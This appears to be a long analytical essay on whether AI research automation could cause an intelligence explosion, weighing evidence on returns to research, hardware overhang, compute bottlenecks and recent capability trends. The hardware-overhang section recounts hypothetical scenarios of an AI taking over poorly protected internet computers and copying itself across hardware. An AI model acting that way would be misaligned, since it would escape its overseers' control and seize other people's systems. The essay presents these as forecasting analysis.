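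Naam has some reason to choose a lower figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares how long a task AI should be able to do, as predicted from test scores, with how long a task it can do according to OpenAI's and Google's reports from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If AI is that much less useful on real research than on tests, the gains from better scores may be small.

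But the gap might only delay the feedback. At one doubling every 131 days, AI would close a 33-fold gap in less than two years. Naam also reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the tests predicted. This slower growth matters more than the gap, because an explosion depends on how fast AI takes over research tasks. Even so, in Tadepalli's central case the time horizon could grow at less than a third of its recent rate and capability would still pass the threshold. Four months of data from one company can't show that growth has slowed by that much.

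Naam's point that keeping up the pace takes ever more resources is harder to answer, because it concerns r itself. Estimates based on staff alone leave out the rapid growth in compute for experiments. If that compute counts as research effort, Tadepalli's estimate of the returns on efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a later METR estimate that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that AI assistance caused most of the increase. This is compatible with Naam's position, because a feedback loop can greatly speed up research without being strong enough to sustain itself once the supply of chips and staff stops growing.

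Naam makes a good case that the loop is too weak today, but this is little evidence of what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is too weak at present, but they note that it has been getting stronger. If AI took over the remaining work, the second quantity could rise several-fold without any change in r. Naam doubts that even a fully automated loop would run away. Whether it would depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the estimates of r are too uncertain to settle the question.

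### How Chan and colleagues weigh the evidence

Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible and consistent with the evidence so far. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on Forethought's work.

They think diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, mainly because of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. To illustrate those estimates, they assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, research would be going ten times as fast as it does today. However, their numbers imply that doubling the researchers working in parallel makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because they also list duplicated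 effort as a reason for diminishing returns. If twice the researchers only doubled the pace, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up after about 23 months. That is still fast, and neither figure includes an initial jump like the one in Davidson and Houlden's model.

They find the evidence on other obstacles weaker. It is mixed on whether experiments will run short of compute, and there is little direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, although Ord shows that this can matter a great deal. On tasks that resist automation, they cite a theoretical model in which AI takes over research on both software and chips. In that model, an explosion can still happen if automation advances fast enough, but nobody knows which tasks will stay unautomated or for how long.

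Data may be a larger obstacle in some fields than in others. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can get around this in fields where they can quickly check their own attempts, such as mathematics and coding. AI research suits this approach well, but biology mostly doesn't, because its feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

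AI could therefore become extremely good at improving AI without improving as quickly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and think it might leave economic growth largely unchanged. They also expect AI progress to come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to almost nothing, training still needs about half as much compute as before, and progress stalls until something improves the other process. Observers could mistake such a spurt for the start of an explosion in AI progress.

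Chan and colleagues think governments should prepare without waiting for better evidence, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They worry most that AI would develop faster than society could adapt, that people would lose control of it, and that whoever had the best systems would escape the usual checks on power. Their first recommendation is that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated their research, since the companies hold most of the evidence.

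### Measurements that could settle it

Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues list what companies could publish without giving away their methods. They want to know how much compute companies have used to train each model since 2024, so that outsiders can measure recent gains in efficiency. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. No public figures exist for how much compute companies use to run AI researchers, although this determines the size of the automated workforce.

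Better records alone couldn't easily show how much staff, compute and AI assistance each contributed, because all three have grown together. Experiments could help separate their effects, and Ho and Whitfill argue for them in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A company could give several similar teams the same chips for experiments but very different amounts of AI labour, then compare how much each team improved the efficiency of training. Repeating the test a year later, starting from the improved methods, would also show how quickly further improvements were getting harder to find.

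## Whether computing power allows a jump or prevents one

Computing power could speed up a takeoff or slow it down. If plenty of chips are available when the decisive software arrives, its owners can run many copies at once. But AI researchers, human or artificial, also need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage would hold them back no matter how many there were.

### Hardware that waits for software

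AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. The number of such systems would then quickly grow from one to many. If the software is instead developed while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a while.

Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser made the argument in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). Suppose computing power keeps getting cheaper, but the algorithms for general intelligence are extremely hard to find. When somebody finally discovers them, AIs could copy themselves across the existing hardware and soon outnumber people.

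In *Hard takeoff*, an essay from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that the changes it has planned would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly protected computers on the internet, or rents others. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast. Even so, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would apply to far more hardware.

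*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, argues that an AI takeoff is likely to be smoother if it comes early. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will arrive when a leading project can only just afford to run it. There will be few spare chips for more copies, so growth will at first be no faster than growth in hardware. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will go on improving while researchers are stuck, so the eventual breakthrough will have a sharp effect. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

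Today's AI doesn't fit either case well. Developers spend about as much on chips as they can afford, which resembles Sandberg's softer case. But running a model takes much less hardware than training it, so even a company that can barely afford the training can run a huge number of copies afterwards.

### From one training run to millions of workers

A rule of thumb gives the number of copies. Let N be the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network, and D the number of tokens in its training data. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, because the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N per token, because the chip also has to work out how to adjust every parameter, and that takes about twice as much work again. So in the time the training took, the same hardware could generate

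6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out. If D is 30 trillion and training takes 90 days, the hardware can generate 90 trillion tokens in that time, or a trillion a day.

Suppose a human worker thinks and writes at the equivalent of 10 tokens, or about seven words, a second for eight hours a day. That makes 288,000 tokens a day, so a trillion tokens would be the daily output of about 3.5 million workers. In practice, about 1.2 million copies of the AI would run day and night, each covering three workers' shifts.

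The estimate depends on several assumptions, some of which make it too high and some too low:

| Assumption | Alternative | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Training takes 90 days | 150 days | 2.1 million |
| A day's work takes 288,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 2 million |
| Chips are as efficient at generating text as at training | A third as efficient | 1.2 million |
| Only the training hardware is available | The company has five times as many chips | 17 million |

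Generating text is less efficient because the model produces its tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Each token also takes more computation when the document is long. But developers now do a good deal of further training after the first stage, so they need more hardware than the formula implies. Using all four alternatives together gives about 2 million, the bottom of the range that Chan and colleagues give.

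The hardest assumption to check is that the model does as much with its tokens as a good researcher does in a day. A weaker model might need ten attempts at a task, or fail every time. Millions of copies of one model would also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so they would probably achieve less than millions of different people. But the leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the research workforce would grow several-fold. That growth would be sudden only if earlier models could do little of the work.

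### How much hardware is idle

Readers of *Superintelligence 6* doubted that any overhang would last until AI reached human level. One of them asked why a system that could read very fast wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was learning to read. Likewise, developers would have bought cheap hardware long before if it helped. Another reader suggested that less capable systems might be unable to use these resources at all, but pointed out that something else would then have to explain the jump in ability, and the overhang could only make that jump larger.

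Language models have developed much as these readers expected. Companies trained them on a large part of the public internet well before the models could do a researcher's job, and have used more chips for almost every generation. Few of those chips are idle. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

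A company could still move chips from other uses, such as serving customers, to running AI researchers, but the gain would be limited. If it already used a quarter of its chips to run AI researchers, using all of them would give it four times as many. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI chips, so a fourfold gain equals about 14 months of ordinary growth. Even a company that had a tenth of the world's AI chips and acquired the rest would gain less than two years. To get ten years ahead of the trend, where AI Impacts starts to call a discontinuity moderate, it would need about 150,000 times as many chips.

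A fourfold increase could matter more than this suggests if an AI was already close to sustaining its own improvement, as Yudkowsky's comparison with the uranium pile implies. But because the AI would already be that close, the extra chips would bring the takeoff forward by about a year at most.

A more efficient algorithm would have a much larger effect, because it would make every chip more useful at once. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far better than the old ones did. If Byrnes is right and somebody finds a different kind of AI that can do a researcher's work with 1% of the computation a language model would need, the hardware that could run 3.5 million workers could run 350 million.

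This is the best argument for an overhang today, and the fact that developers already use their chips doesn't refute it. Companies have good commercial reasons to fill data centres with chips for language models, and those chips would be available for whatever replaced language models. The boom in AI spending therefore makes a missing component more dangerous if there is one, but no more likely to exist. If the new method needed special chips or long training runs, most of the hardware would take months or years to become useful.

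### Why research needs experiments

Nobody can reliably predict from theory whether a new network design or training method will improve a large model. Researchers have to train models with and without the change and compare them. Doing this at full size for every idea would take too much computing power, so they test most ideas on small models and hope the results hold for large ones.

Findings from small models sometimes don't hold for larger ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how developers should divide a growing compute budget between larger models and more data, and recommended putting most of it into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations give similar results for models of the size that Kaplan's team tested but diverge for larger ones, so a company that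 followed the first would have wasted more compute the more it used.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how common this is. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same standard. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the tested changes, including the move from LSTMs (an older kind of network) to transformers, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated each other.

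They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy standard and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The trend implies a gain of about 350-fold at the amount of compute that notable models typically used in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their estimate of the total efficiency gain for 2012 to 2023 from about 7,000-fold to 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, the transformer accounts for 72% of the revised total, and a better division between model size and data accounts for another 16%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues, put the transformer's share at about 20%.

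The 350-fold figure is uncertain because the largest models in the experiment had only 29 million parameters, and the notable models of 2023 used vastly more compute. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the estimate. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs. But the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale doesn't depend on the exact number.

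If many important ideas are like this, a shortage of compute delays their benefits and also makes them harder to find, because in a small experiment they look like other modest improvements. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better. A large number of AI researchers restricted to small experiments could discard the best ideas.

The same finding makes a jump somewhat more plausible. The transformer's advantage grew over several years because training runs were growing. Today the large clusters already exist, so a similar idea could go from a small test to a full-sized training run within months, and the developers might not know how good it was until the run was well under way.

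### Two estimates that disagree

If millions of AIs did research on the chips that a few thousand human researchers use now, each would have very little to experiment with. Suppose 2,000 people have 100,000 chips for experiments, or 50 each. With 3.5 million AIs, there would be one chip for every 35 of them. Whether they could still make fast progress depends on how far more thought can make up for fewer experiments each.

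Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute, using data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the stock of chips limits the pace of research however many researchers are added. In that second case, an intelligence explosion without more chips would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find in this way, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI's help.

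In their first version, the elasticity is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies responded by using far more of it per researcher. At this value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher. The two inputs replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

The second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for research and its largest model takes 10 units to train. It can run ten experiments at that size. If both numbers grow fivefold, it can still run only ten. The cost of these experiments has risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a value below zero, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.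 An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version because it keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In the first version, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently, although they describe the results of this check as similar.

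Comparing the two versions is still useful because it shows that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a software-driven explosion looks unlikely, but it remains possible if researchers can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size.

### Ways around the limit

The most important workaround is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers could predict a full-sized result from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-sized experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain of this kind speeds up research but doesn't change whether it can keep accelerating. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at prediction.

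There is some reason to think that careful analysis could substitute for larger experiments. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's recipe partly to the small size of the models, but also to the way his team counted parameters and to one of the training settings. A more careful analysis of the same small experiments might have come much closer to the right answer. Millions of AI systems doing research, with plenty of time to think, could check for such mistakes more thoroughly than people do.

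They could also choose their experiments better. A company that runs 1,000 tests to find ten useful ideas could get the same result from 100 if its researchers could tell beforehand which 900 would fail. Forethought adds that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs. This helps if the experiments can stay the same size, but not in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where the computing power needed for the largest models grows as fast as the algorithms improve.

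Some improvements need few, if any, large experiments. An AI that rewrites code to run faster can time the new version in seconds and check that the output hasn't changed. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. Gains like this are easy to verify but limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double its speed.

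With these workarounds, a chip shortage is unlikely to stop software progress altogether. They are a weaker reason to expect progress to be a hundred times as fast, because most of them depend on AI having better research judgement than people, and nobody has measured how much compute good judgement can save.

### How fast the hardware is growing

The supply of AI chips will keep growing during a takeoff that lasts a year or more. The world's stock is growing 3.3-fold a year, which doubles it about every seven months. A company whose own stock grew at that rate could go from 3.5 million AI workers to more than 11 million in a year without any improvement in software. That is very fast growth for a workforce, but it is gradual because the chips arrive over many months.

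Sales of better AI help pay for more chips, which allow better AI in turn. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that limits on power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could hold back the supply of chips.

AI could also speed up hardware growth. It already helps design chips, and better chips allow better AI. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a loop in which AI improves chip design from one in which AI and robots build more factories. Both are slower than the software loop, mainly because a better design doesn't improve the chips that companies already own.

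Suppose AI doubles the performance of new chips overnight, and factories can switch to the new design at once. If the stock of computing power was growing 3.3-fold a year, it now grows by about 21% in the first month instead of about 10%. After a year it is 5.6 times its original size instead of 3.3 times. A software improvement that doubled efficiency could have the same effect as doubling the whole stock on the day companies installed it.

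Chip research is also harder to automate. Much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another within companies that don't develop AI, and engineers have to test their designs on physical equipment. Automating the factories would require advanced robots.

But the slower loops may be more likely to sustain themselves. Setting aside obstacles such as regulation and war, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip design alone and 80% for chip production alone. In the past, each doubling of the resources devoted to hardware research has come with about five doublings in the computation that a dollar buys. And if robots can build all the equipment needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. The percentages are rough judgements from March 2025, and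 the one for chip production assumes a degree of automation that is still far off.

If a software-driven explosion stalled for lack of compute, the slowdown might therefore be temporary. New chips would allow more experiments and larger training runs, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, larger runs would also make some existing ideas more valuable. Progress could then speed up again, at a pace that depended on how quickly people or machines could build factories and power stations.

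## Whether AI progress so far has been smooth or sudden

AI Impacts defines a moderate discontinuity as a step worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress accelerates when the trend only gets steeper, with models arriving sooner or each improving a bit more than the last. AI has clearly accelerated since 2024. A discontinuity is much harder to find, although recent results in mathematics come close.

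### The length of tasks AI can do

The best-known record of AI progress is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's horizon is the human working time at which its success rate falls to 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, so a model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes to complete a task that takes a person five hours.

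METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days measured from 2023, and every 89 days measured from 2024. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 110 days. Growth has therefore risen from about 3.6-fold a year to about tenfold. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

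Even a large step between two models is small by AI Impacts' standard. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours and 20 minutes. Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, that gain would have taken seven and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was about five months ahead of the earlier trend. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even at 66 hours it would have been less than two years ahead.

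The estimates are uncertain because METR has few long tasks. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR revised the set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR timed its best people on the hardest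 tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI would have progressed faster than the chart shows.

Long horizons may also become less meaningful. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR points out that a typical one-hour task is hard to divide, while people routinely split a year-long project among a team. She says an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any length by splitting them up. She doubts this would fully work, because somebody still has to understand the whole project. If it mostly worked, though, the measured horizon could rise sharply after only a modest improvement in the AI.

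The biggest limit of METR's time horizon plot is that it uses tasks with answers METR can check, which are the kind AI companies can most easily train models on. METR's November report also covered work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

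### The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Data that OpenAI published on 22 November showed a much sharper change. Before a language model learns to answer questions, developers pretrain it to predict the next token in existing text. The model gives each possible token a probability. If it typically gives the correct one a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 1.39 in this case, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction underlies most advances in AI.

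Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for METR. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the bend and about 14% a year after it.

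Since 0.156 ÷ 0.022 is about 7.1, a year at the new pace brings as much progress as seven years at the old one. After that year, the loss would be about six years ahead of the old trend, because one year would have passed anyway. AI Impacts requires ten years for a jump, and this gain would be spread across several models, so the bend is a very large acceleration rather than a jump. If the new pace lasted 20 months, the loss would be ten years ahead, but this would count as a jump only if one model supplied most of the gain.

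The old pace is also an odd standard because it was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had already reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026. Seven "years of progress" at that rate are therefore less impressive than they sound.

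The pseudonymous writer gw thinks OpenAI was simply catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw says the company failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of research at once and use the much larger supply of chips it had built up. This explanation fits the flat stretch as well as the bend. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas it should keep falling quickly if AI's help with research is the main cause. Nine months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

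Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024. That change can't have caused a bend in 2026, but it could have distorted the earlier slope and therefore the factor of seven. The sample is also all code, so a model with better training data for programming might improve more on this test than at predicting other text.

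Small experiments suggest that most pretraining progress comes from work on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of the public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Collecting and filtering text tends to improve in many small steps. But the models were tiny by current standards, and better designs probably matter more at larger scales.

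### The same models on other measures

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. From late 2024 they used it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that none of this affects pretraining loss. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own loss curve on 4 December. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but general capability scores of 127 and 149.

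The Epoch Capabilities Index scores finished models, so its trend is different. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 3.6-fold a year | tenfold a year | 2024 |
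| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | −0.022 a year | −0.156 a year | February 2026 |
| WeirdML V2 | steady | steady | no change |

WeirdML V2 is a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests progress on it may not have accelerated because recent training focuses on other conditions.

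The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for a jump in the index. The record was 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini raised it to 136.6 in September. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 13 months instead of three, so o1-mini was less than a year ahead. Between GPT-4 and June 2024, the record had risen by only about 3 points a year, but even at that rate o1-mini was only two years ahead.

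On the index, OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and their pace did not change again in early 2026. On pretraining loss, they barely improved through 2024 and 2025, and then their pace rose sevenfold. METR proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises in Swedish. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and loss doesn't measure this gain. Test scores depend on both prediction and the use of those extra tokens, so the two measures can change pace at different times. METR describes this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

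### What happens inside the laboratories

AI companies know more about their own progress than outsiders do, but much of what they publish measures activity rather than progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025.

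These figures don't mean that research goes four times as fast, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures. It counts eight hours as a workday, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. Agents spend some of that time on failed attempts and jobs nobody would have bothered to do by hand. The rise in experiments may also reflect the company's larger supply of chips. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. In November OpenAI added that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

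If writing code takes half of a project's time and agents make that part five times as fast, the project takes 60% as long as before. The company would then report five times as much code per hour of coding, though the whole project went only about 1.7 times as fast. A direct estimate of progress is therefore a better measure than any count of code or agents.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted such an estimate using private data. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and attributed most of the speedup to AI assistance. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

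The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it a year later because it started late. The leading models aren't improving at four times the original rate, as they should be if AI assistance had added a second doubling.

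The few published data points fit more than one curve. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another pseudonymous writer redrew METR's graph to show a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a steeper trend fits quite well. METR's view deserves more weight because it saw far more evidence than its critics, but outsiders cannot check how much of the doubling came from AI's own work.

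Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier no matter who was doing the research.

### Sudden results in mathematics

Mathematics shows how a steep but steady trend can have abrupt effects. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous single-year record was four.

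By this measure, six months brought more than 34 years' worth of progress. Counted as a single step, that progress would be a discontinuity of over 33 years, well above AI Impacts' threshold. But it came from many separate proofs spread across the six months, so it is fairer to call it an extreme acceleration, though the distinction hardly matters to a mathematician whose problem was solved in a particular week. It is still the closest thing to a jump in the recent record.

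No jump in the underlying ability is necessary to explain it. Suppose a proof needs 500 steps in a row, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI that makes a mistake in 1% of steps succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If its error rate halves every four months, its chance of success goes like this:

| Months | Errors per step | Chance of a complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.7% |
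| 4 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.25% | 29% |
| 12 | 0.125% | 53% |

In one year the AI goes from almost always failing to succeeding more than half the time, even though its error rate fell at a constant pace. Real systems check their work and try again, which changes the numbers, but a similar threshold remains. A developer can also run the new system on every problem on the list at once, while a human mathematician who suddenly became brilliant would have to work through them one at a time.

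A wave like this may partly come from clearing a backlog. At 32 problems every six months, the other 68 would last about 13 months, though they are presumably harder on average. The count also depends on which problems people choose to try. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

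Updates to records can also cause a spurt in the number of problems listed as solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. For some, people had only rediscovered a solution that was years old. This is less likely to distort djbinder's list, because somebody would probably have noticed an old solution to one of the most discussed problems in mathematics.

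### How long AI takes to cross the human range

Yudkowsky argues that the range of human ability is narrow, which implies that AI will go quickly from the level of the weakest people to that of the strongest. But chess programs took about 40 years to go from beating a beginner in the late 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. Go programs took about 30 years to go from beginner level in the 1980s to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

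More recent crossings of the human range have been faster. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with about three times as many errors as a practised person, and by 2015 the best programs made fewer errors than that person. In software, GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes in March 2023. Less than three years later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, an increase that covers most of the range from trivial chores to serious professional work.

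Whether progress looks smooth or sudden depends heavily on where the measured range begins. Go programs had been improving since the 1980s, but the last part of that 30-year climb was very quick. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. The change would have looked sudden to somebody who began paying attention only when programs could first challenge professionals. Yudkowsky's prediction looks better for recent systems than for older ones, partly because spending on AI has grown so much.

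In AI research, models already match or beat skilled people on many of METR's coding tasks but are only borderline at designing a useful evaluation. Because AI reaches human level at different times in different skills, it could pass people gradually overall, even if it crosses the range of human ability in each skill within months.

### Why the scale matters

Chess ratings, which Ord uses as an example, show how the choice of scale can change the shape of a trend. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means that a player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Suppose a program starts 800 points below the world champion and gains 50 points a year:

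| Year | Rating compared with champion | Odds against champion | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

For the same program, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of points won follows an S-curve. Anyone who watched only the last column would see the program barely improve for eight years, then quickly come to win most of the points, then improve slowly again.

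The scale also affects how large a jump appears. If a new version gains 400 points at once in year 16, that is eight years of progress at 50 points a year, which falls short of AI Impacts' threshold. The same gain raises the odds from 1 to 10, which is also eight years of progress if the trend in the odds is exponential. But a straight line through the odds for the previous eight years rises by only about 0.11 a year, which makes the same step worth 80 years. Changing the scale doesn't change the result as long as the trend line is converted too. The disagreement is about which curve would have continued, as it was with the *Great Eastern*.

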